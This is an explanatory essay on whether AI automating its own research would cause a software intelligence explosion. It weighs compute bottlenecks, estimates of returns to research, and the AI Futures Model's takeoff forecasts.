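This argument fails if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. When algorithms improve, the largest models improve too, so a company with fixed chips can't run more of these near-frontier experiments. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving.

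One commenter objected that each company might have kept its own number of experiments steady. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million could still use half its training compute for 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run.

How much limited compute holds back faster researchers depends heavily on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Training on human feedback is a possible example. It worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one AI researcher Forethought interviewed thought it might not have improved GPT-2. If so, no number of experiments on GPT-2-sized models would have shown its value.

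*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. That may mean the best improvements work only in large models. But companies may also have found algorithms that suit large models because those were what they planned to build. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds.

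A company could also train smaller models than its compute allows. One commenter imagined AI researchers limiting a training run to about 10^25 FLOP, perhaps a thousandth of the largest run their company could do, so that they could run many experiments near full size. The commenter estimated that this would set them back by a little over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Researchers who worked ten times as fast at the smaller scale would make that up in about five months, if improvements at that scale didn't run out first.

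### What the past says about ρ

The first commenter under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that the formula limits the gains from compute in the same way as the gains from labour. If today's AI companies had all their staff but only an abacus to compute with, the formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights implies that switching to modern chips could speed up their research only about sixfold, which is absurd.

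A strongly negative ρ also seems inconsistent with the history of AI research. The commenter estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If ρ were strongly negative, either labour would be the only limit by now, or compute would have been the only limit in 2012 and extra researchers would have been nearly useless then, and neither seems right.

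Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simplest form of the formula. But he replied that the abacus case doesn't start with equal weights, because a company with an abacus would pay almost nothing for another AI researcher, while real companies pay heavily for both researchers and chips. He also thought the history was less of a problem if C stands for near-frontier experiments, since their number has changed far less than the number of chips.

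### What AI companies' spending suggests

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can, then

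ln(C/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company uses about σ% more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from this relationship, and then did so again with C as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
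|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Google DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A σ of 2.58 means that labour easily replaces compute, so limited compute doesn't cap research. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

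The two versions give opposite answers because compute gets cheaper in one and more expensive in the other. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls tenfold, and a company spends a larger share of its budget on compute. The company seems to be switching to the cheaper input, so labour and compute look like substitutes. But if a useful experiment now takes a hundred times as many calculations, each experiment costs ten times as much. The company is then spending a larger share on an input that has become more expensive, presumably because it can't do without it.

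Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version, but they note that if the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed its result, which counts against the optimistic answer. They also describe their results as similar in every check, but the 0.89 in the table is below 1, which would make labour and compute weak complements instead of substitutes. However, the estimate is too uncertain to exclude 1.

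The pessimistic estimate is also less extreme than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu account for uncertainty in their data, the standard error of the −0.10 estimate is about 0.42, so a 95% interval extends to about 0.72. That is close to the manufacturing figure, and with equal weights it would let research go almost six times as fast.

The biggest problem is the data. Research compute is so poorly documented that Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would still be valid if the true ratio were different but constant. But fixing the ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input the second version is meant to study. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

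AI companies also probably don't choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. They can't hire and train good researchers as fast as they would like, they pay researchers largely in shares that have risen sharply in value, and they may buy chips to serve future customers. If a company has more chips per researcher than it would choose for research alone, its spending doesn't show how well chips and researchers can replace each other.

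### How much weight does compute deserve?

The cap depends as much on the weight a as on ρ, although most of the argument has been about ρ. Davidson sets a at 0.5 for simplicity. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for 59–75% of AI companies' research spending. In a competitive market, this share should equal a, so they set a at about two-thirds.

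By contrast, a commenter on Whitfill and Wu's estimate guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers might raise its output by 50%, while doubling its chips might raise it by only 18%. Those figures imply an a of about 0.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the results of a poll in which researchers imagined losing 90% of their compute, and got an a in between, at about 0.4.

| ρ | Cap if a = 0.3 | Cap if a = 0.5 | Cap if a = 2/3 |
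|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 412 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | About 3,100 | 102 | 15 |

Changing a from one side of the table to the other affects the cap as much as moving across the whole disputed range of ρ. With a at two-thirds, Davidson's lower limit of −0.2 for ρ gives a cap of about 8, which is below what he considers plausible. To defend a higher cap, he would need either a ρ closer to zero or a reason to think that spending understates the value of labour.

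An experiment could settle more than further arguments about spending. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still described the evidence on substitution between labour and compute as inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary both the labour and the compute that teams receive, using AI labour instead of people to keep the cost down. They also say it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this question.

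The cheapest method they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would give a good estimate of *a* but a poor one of ρ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41-fold if it is 0, and no manager could tell those apart. To estimate ρ, an experiment would have to change the amount of labour by a factor of hundreds, which is practical only with AI labour.

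### Slow corporations

Nobody has observed a company with far more research labour than today's companies have, so one thought experiment starts with a company that has much less. It compares three imaginary companies that each use the same total compute, equal to ten million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
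| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | A typical mix after rapid hiring | Like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is NormalCorp after AI takes over its research. Its AIs think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year gives them 50 years of thinking time, but to them the chips seem to run 50 times slower.

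SlowCorp would surely achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp would in its year, despite having the same total compute. The thought experiment's proposers guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they argue that automation should speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is about twentyfold.

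The step from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp, like the earlier example of 300 slow researchers, assumes that gaining labour speeds research up about as much as losing it slows research down. In the formula, this is true if ρ is 0, when multiplying labour by 50 speeds research up about 7-fold and dividing it by 50 slows research down about 7-fold. But if ρ is −0.4, the same gain speeds research up only 3.5-fold, while the same loss slows it down about 14-fold. A sceptic can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

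The proposers answer that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of labour ran out at exactly the level of today's researchers. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly could use the same argument to conclude that researchers as fast as ours would barely help them. Davidson replies that we have evidence about how close we are to the point where more labour stops helping, because real researchers complain that they don't have enough compute, whereas the slow aliens would hardly have time to use the chips they had.

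The current balance between compute and researchers might not be a coincidence, since companies choose how much to spend on each. A company that needs both would keep buying whichever was holding it back, until more of just one did little good. The proposers accept that this could happen but doubt that it explains much, because no company can hire a person who thinks 50 times as fast, whatever the salary. That is a fair answer about speed, but it is weaker for the number of researchers, which companies can increase.

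Another objection is that SlowCorp struggles partly because its methods were designed for a different kind of company. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish an ordinary large training run in a week. If AI research had always had so many chips and so little time, people would have developed faster training runs and more automated searches. Adjusting for this makes SlowCorp look less hopeless, which weakens the case for a large speed-up.

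One commenter suggested a fairer version in which SlowCorp has 200,000 chips for 50 years, but its staff work only one four-hour day each year. This company would probably get more done, because it could run long experiments between working days. The proposers ask readers to ignore differences in how long a run can take, but a real automated company couldn't ignore them, because thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run.

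### Thirty copies of every colleague

Researchers who run experiments may have better intuitions about this than people working from a formula. In the Forethought interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for one of their multipliers, five researchers imagined 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, which would make research labour 900 times as large. The copies ran on additional chips, so they took none away from experiments, and the company's ordinary compute kept growing at its recent rate.

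Each researcher first considered a project they had worked on, and then AI progress as a whole.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for the next 3 years' worth, 2 to 2.5 for 10, 3 for 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 |
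| 5 | No estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 |

Most of the interviewees said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so more researchers wouldn't help enormously. But they disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected it to be rapid at first but soon shrink, while researchers 1 and 5 expected progress to get faster. One interviewee thought that improvements in algorithms would get smaller once the easy advances were gone, unless compute grew too. Another expected a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thought that abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work needed to find it.

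They also disagreed about how much waste there was to remove. One thought companies already used their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. Another thought better management could bring large gains, because some teams do work of doubtful value and executives can't keep track of everything. Small experiments seemed to offer the easiest gains, since writing the code usually takes longer than running them. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, also needs few chips, so one researcher expected AI staff to produce many more specialized models.

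The most ambitious suggestion was to organize the AI copies into a large institution, have it work on scientific problems and train the next model on what it produced. That model would learn from better work than any single copy could do. Others thought the copies should first earn money to buy more chips, or build laboratories that could supply real-world data faster. A company that did either would no longer have fixed compute.

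The interviews fit the formula reasonably well, but they can't show whether the speed-up has a cap. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived a speed-up of about 10 for software progress from the answers. With 900 times the labour, the formula gives about 10 both when a is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2 and when a is two-thirds and ρ is 0. The first pair of values caps the speed-up at 32, while the second sets no cap, and a million times the labour would make software progress 100 times as fast.

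## Does progress accelerate once AI does all the research?

Forethought's interviewees imagined a fixed increase in research labour, to 900 times today's. Once AI takes over research, though, the amount of labour changes with every discovery. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, which then find the next improvement sooner. But the easy improvements also run out. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

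### The Jones equation

Economists often describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, R is research output, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives the growth rate of S, R × S^(−β). If R stays constant and β is 1, each doubling of S takes twice as long as the one before.

Once AI does the research, R grows along with S. Suppose R is proportional to S^α. If α were 1, doubling software efficiency would double research output. The true value is probably well below 1, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share chips. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

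S^(α−β)

Progress accelerates if α is larger than β, meaning r = α/β is above 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold and emphasizes that this threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with AIs that each write one paper a month. When the AIs have written enough papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many AIs. In one case each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes 1.5 times as many.

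| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (r = 0.63) | Months | Papers needed (r = 1.71) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But when r is 1.71, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. In reality, progress would slow long before that, because no algorithm can get unlimited ability out of a fixed set of chips.

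Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to today's pace of AI progress from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

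Those figures assume that α is 1. Forethought's later model uses a median of 0.3. With that value and an r of 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 63%, and the time until the formula reaches infinity grows from about 81 days to about 230. r determines whether progress accelerates, and both r and α affect how quickly.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, using data on human researchers. If software has improved at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of improving it. r then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives estimates for several fields, and Eth and Davidson list the central values.

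| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Whole US economy | About 0.3 |

Epoch AI gives most weight to Stockfish, because its developers measure how much each update improves its play and record how many tests they run. For the other kinds of software, the estimates use a single average rate of improvement and approximate research effort by the number of published authors. None of the software estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1. The computer vision estimate, for example, has a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

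These figures also leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Eth and Davidson raise the estimates to allow for both, which gives an r of about 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. With hardware held constant, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60%.

### Forethought's simulation

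In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what happens after the same 900-fold increase in research labour. They build their estimate of r in steps.

| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training can also produce smarter AI | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after training, too | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
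| No larger chip supply brings new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 depends on how useful smarter researchers are. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a twofold gain in training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. The drop from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two estimates of progress in image recognition. One found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while the other, which tracked the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months.

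The simulations vary the starting value of r from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the probability that progress initially accelerates at a little under 60%. In each simulation, r then falls steadily and reaches zero when software can't improve any further.

That limit is the biggest guess in the model. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in thirty years of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore reduce the training compute by a factor of about 10,000. They expect further gains from better learning material and from learning algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. They allow for a total improvement of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

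| Progress at the recent pace | Probability of fitting it into a year | Into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Each year of progress in this table includes gains from both software and compute, so fitting three years of progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress.

The 60% is not the probability of runaway acceleration. With every input at its median, the model's steps give about 26 doublings of software in the first year, compared with 4 a year recently. That is 6.5 years of software progress at the recent pace, or just over 3 years of AI progress. The pace starts at 8 times the recent one, peaks at a little over 9 times after about three months, and falls below 3 times by the end of the year. Nearly all the gain comes from the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and very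 little from later acceleration.

Earlier AI could also use up easy improvements before full automation. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI's help increases gradually over five years. The probability of at least ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%, but they attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant limits they used for the earlier starting point.

Under their main model, they estimate roughly a 20% chance that progress will be faster than AI 2027's median forecast, so that forecast is aggressive by their standards but not extreme.

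### Training the next model

A new algorithm may not help much until a company trains a model with it, and the largest training runs take months. If each new generation of AI researchers took that long to train, progress could not keep accelerating, however high r was.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could make the next run three times as short and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before. Any number of runs then fits into

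2 ÷ (1 − k) months

This is 8 months if k is 0.75 and 20 months if k is 0.9. Companies could also improve models without training them from scratch, for instance by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools. Davidson earlier estimated that retraining would make the transition from the first fully automated research to superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

One variant of the Forethought simulation accounts for retraining by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical software intelligence explosion, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software. With retraining it takes six, because the company uses one of them to shorten training runs. Including retraining hardly changes the published probabilities.

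This treatment may be too optimistic, because efficiency gains shorten a run only if they remove calculations that have to happen one after another. Otherwise the run needs fewer chips but may take nearly as long. The company then has to find other ways to shorten training, which the simulation doesn't model.

### Is r 4, or below 1?

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a workshop where experts disagreed about how rapid or important the automation of AI research would be. Published estimates of r differ just as widely.

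Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast implies an r of about 4. In their worked example, humans working without AI would take 5 years to get AI from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, which amounts to 0.585 doublings of total research. Their survey suggested that the better AI would make progress about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings of speed. Dividing 2.3 by 0.585 gives an r of about 4. If the step took 10 years, r would be only 2.3.

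Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the disagreement mainly to how to count new abilities. Efficiency studies usually measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to know how much more compute a 2015 algorithm would need to match a 2025 AI. That number could be enormous, or infinite if the old algorithm could never learn some of the new skills. They think doubling r, as Davidson does, isn't enough to account for this.

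They are right that efficiency studies can miss new abilities, but getting from 1.2 to 4 would take a very large correction. If the other adjustments in Forethought's calculation stayed the same, doubling training efficiency would have to help research as much as having about 100 times as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it helps as much as having 4 times as many.

Epoch AI's researchers have argued for lower values. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* accepts that runaway software progress would be about as likely as not if it depended only on researchers' effort. But researchers also need data from experiments. Experiment compute has grown about three- or fourfold a year, and AI software has improved at about the same rate, so the growth in compute may have made much of the software progress possible. If labour replaces compute only as easily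 as it replaces capital in manufacturing, runaway progress would end before software improved tenfold.

Ho and Whitfill's calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a low r even if labour can replace compute more easily than that. They use OpenAI's compute spending and staff since late 2022 as the research inputs, with compute getting two-thirds of the weight. The continuous annual growth rates are 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for training efficiency, where 1.1 means roughly tripling each year. Efficiency growth divided by input growth is then

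1.1 ÷ (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This ratio applies when both inputs grow. If only labour grows, just a third of the effect remains, so r is about 0.3.

Ho and Whitfill point out several weaknesses in their data. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so counting universities would raise r. The efficiency figure leaves out some of the gains that Forethought counts. Applying Forethought's adjustments for smarter AI and for improvements after training would raise r to about 0.9, before any reduction for a fixed scale of hardware.

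Much of the remaining disagreement is about the step in Forethought's calculation that removes growth in experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden cut r by a quarter at that step, while Ho and Whitfill cut it by two-thirds. If Davidson and Houlden had cut it by half, their final estimate would have been 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow from the start.

Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that growing compute hasn't let companies run more near-frontier experiments, so compute growth contributed less to past progress than it seems. But this argument also supports the sceptics' case, because Whitfill and Wu found almost no sign that labour could replace such experiments. If labour can't replace them, α falls towards zero as AI labour grows, and r falls below 1 no matter how slowly ideas get harder to find.

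Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments and data matter, but expect r to stay well above 1. They also think Epoch AI's *GATE* model sets the limit on software efficiency far too low. Its default maximum is 10,000 times today's level, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's 2023 model.

### Are copies as good as new colleagues?

Estimates of r based on human researchers assume that doubling the number of AI copies will help as much as doubling the number of people did. One critic objected that copies of one AI share its blind spots, while new human colleagues bring different training and ideas.

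The usual reply is that hiring people also has diminishing returns. A company that wants a thousand more researchers has to accept less talented people as it hires, while the thousandth copy of an AI researcher is as good as the first. Copies can also study different subjects and work on different problems.

The loss from using copies instead of independent researchers affects acceleration only if it grows with the number of copies. A one-time penalty, such as the discount for lost diversity in AI 2027's multipliers, slows progress but doesn't change r. But if each doubling of copies is worth less than a doubling of independent researchers, r falls. At Forethought's median r of 1.2, progress stops accelerating if twice as many copies are worth less than about 1.8 times as many independent researchers. Nobody has measured this for AI researchers, and Davidson and Houlden say they know of no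 good evidence even for the more general penalty for working in parallel.

Trammell argues that past growth rates are more informative when they imply a low r than a high one. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, software progress won't explode on a fixed supply of chips. But if software has improved faster, an explosion still requires AI researchers to keep getting better at dividing up their work.

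The limited value of extra copies is a weaker objection to acceleration if AI improves mainly by getting smarter. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would probably achieve little. Yet most models of an intelligence explosion treat AI progress as an increase in the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill don't know how to convert intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers, or whether that would raise or lower r. If smarter AIs also choose better experiments, progress could accelerate even when extra copies add almost nothing.

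## How does the AI Futures Model combine these limits?

The AI Futures Model simulates one leading AI company continuously, instead of relying on guesses about the speed-up from AI at a few milestones. It calculates how much coding the company's people and AIs can do, how many experiments its coders and chips can handle, how well the company chooses those experiments, and how fast software improves as a result. Better software makes the AIs more capable, which changes how much coding they can do, and the cycle repeats.

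### Once around the loop

The model divides coding into many tasks. People can do all of them, but AI can do a task only after effective compute (training compute times software efficiency) has reached the level that the task requires. The labour on task i is

Gᵢ = human labour + ηᵢ × compute for AI coders

where ηᵢ is the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of compute. It is zero until AI can do the task, and then it rises as AI improves. Total coding labour is

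L = (average of Gᵢ⁻²)^(−1/2)

This is the average from Jones's model of research tasks with θ at −2, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gain from automating the rest. Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks and does them almost instantly. L rises only 1.4-fold if people keep working on the same tasks as before, but 2.8-fold if they all move to the half AI can't do. The model assumes the company assigns people in the best way, so the company gets the larger gain. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same calculation gives a 32-fold gain.

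The model takes the square root of coding labour, L, because adding coders helps less than speeding them up by the same factor. Multiplying L by 100 therefore has the same effect as making coders ten times as fast.

Experiments need both coding and chips. The model combines them with the constant-elasticity function:

experiment throughput = (a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (√L)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is experiment compute, and the exponent of 0.65 means that ten times the compute counts as only 4.5 times as much. The median value of ρ is −0.155, within the range that Davidson considers plausible. With equal weights, a hundred times the coding labour would raise throughput only 2.9-fold. Unlimited coding labour would raise it further, but the forecasters are very unsure how far, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 for the speed-up.

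Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. In the December settings, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand has 3.7, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold. AI replaces human researchers once it becomes better than them, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs.

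This average rises slowly at first. By a rough calculation from the December settings, an AI with the median researcher's taste raises the company's average by about 12%, because it replaces only the weaker half of the staff. An AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%, and one that matches the best researcher in a thousand raises it 3.4-fold.

The model then multiplies taste by throughput:

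research effort = taste × experiment throughput

With a hundred times the coding labour, research effort rises to about 3.2 times its original level if the AI has median research taste, and to almost 10 times if the AI's taste matches the best researcher's. Scarce chips limit the gains from more coding labour but not the gains from better taste.

Research effort improves software according to the Jones equation, in which ideas get harder to find. In the median case, β is about 0.315, so each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs 24% more research effort to keep software improving at the same rate. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives the new effective compute. At that level, AI can do more of the coding tasks, needs less compute for the ones it could already do, and has better research taste.

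The company's chips keep increasing throughout, unlike in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. Fixed shares of them go to training, experiments and AI coders.

### Three stages

The AI Futures Project uses the same equations throughout but divides the results into three stages, because different parts of the loop matter most at different times.

Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace the company's entire coding staff. In the December version, the forecasters extended METR's trend in time horizons and guessed how long a time horizon an AC would need. The date depends on how quickly effective compute grows, with any help from AI, and on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

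Stage 2 runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human's. This stage goes quickly if coding automation speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste when the AC arrives, or if its taste improves fast. In the model with Kokotajlo's December settings, AI makes coders effectively ten times as fast in May 2030 and reaches the median researcher's taste at about the same time.

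After the SAR, people no longer contribute to the research. Stage 3 continues through the superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It includes a milestone that AI 2027 lacked, the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, an AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. The forecasters call their conversion from research skill to general ability very rough.

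Some simulations get from SAR to ASI in months. In others, progress slows so much that the company has to wait for more chips.

### Why the forecast moved by five years

With median settings, the model put the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031, five years later than the old model did. AI Futures Project divided this difference into four parts.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the model's settings, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
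| Less help from AI before the SC | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | About 1 year |

Most of the first year came from new data. Time horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, which accounts for about 0.6 years. They did not count the strong performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% reliability, which suggested faster progress.

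The two years in the next row came from accounting for diminishing returns, which the old model neglected, and lowering its estimates of how much early AIs would help. So the forecast moved mainly because the forecasters changed their model, not because AI progress fell short of their expectations.

The gap also depends on which version of the old forecast is the baseline. It is five years relative to the version in which growth in time horizons accelerates, but 3.25 years relative to the version in which each doubling takes equally long, which gave a date of September 2028.

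### Acceleration from better taste alone

Once AI does all the research and extra coding labour adds little, progress can still accelerate if AI's research taste improves fast enough. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The forecasters test for it by holding compute and coding fixed, ignoring any upper limit on intelligence, and checking whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

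Suppose taste rises in proportion to effective compute to the power m. With compute fixed, each doubling of software then multiplies taste by 2^m, while the research effort needed to keep up the pace rises by a factor of 2^β. The length of each doubling of research speed, relative to the one before, is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In December's median case, m was 0.248, so a doubling of software raised taste by about 19%. But the company needed 24% more research effort, so progress slowed. The formula gives b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027's takeoff model, b was about 0.7.

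The uncertainty is large. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as quickly as in AI 2027. Forethought's simulation gave a higher chance of initial acceleration, but it relied mainly on studies of training efficiency. The estimate of m instead comes from AI's past progress through the range of human ability.

Takeoff could still be fast with b above 1, because real companies would keep adding chips and coding labour would still help a little. In December, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of getting from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of getting there in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

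Small differences in the taste settings can change the forecast. In an April 2026 comment at AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote that the "taste slope", which measures how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, was by far the most important setting for takeoff. Kokotajlo set it to 3.0 and Lifland set it to 2.1. Changing only that number in Kokotajlo's version lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

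By August, new evidence had moved Lifland's views closer to Kokotajlo's. P-Zero Research, a new organization that tests AI's research taste, had shared early results with the forecasters. According to AI Futures Project, the results showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 performing about as well as "expert humans" on tasks whose answers P-Zero could check. Lifland raised both of his taste settings, and Brendan Halstead also drew on the results for his first published estimates. Kokotajlo left his slope unchanged because it was already higher than theirs.

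The last column below is a rough calculation from the formula for b, with everything except taste at Lifland's December values.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best researcher's taste relative to the median | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.20 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | 4 | 0.89 |

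Progress accelerates when b is below 1, and the three forecasters' best guesses include values both above and below 1. Tasks with checkable answers can't show which guesses are right, because much of research taste is choosing a direction before anyone knows whether it will work, and AI may be improving more slowly at that.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The weakest part of the December model was the time horizon that an AC would need. By April, Kokotajlo estimated it at one year of human work at 80% reliability, while Lifland estimated 125 years. Kokotajlo thinks an AC could succeed less often and would face shorter tasks. The difference in task length comes partly from how he and Lifland count time when many people work on a task in parallel.

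This disagreement explained most of the gap between their dates. In a comment, Lifland changed Kokotajlo's settings one at a time. Raising the current doubling time from 4 months to his own 4.5 moved the AC from June to October 2028. Raising the required time horizon to 125 years moved it to December 2029, a month after Lifland's own date.

A 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each. In the model it took only 14 months, because the doublings get shorter as the time horizon grows. Assuming shorter doublings makes the choice of threshold matter less, but it adds a large uncertainty. In December, replacing this assumption with steady growth delayed Kokotajlo's AC date by five years, to 2034. Steady growth at the faster recent rate gave 2030.

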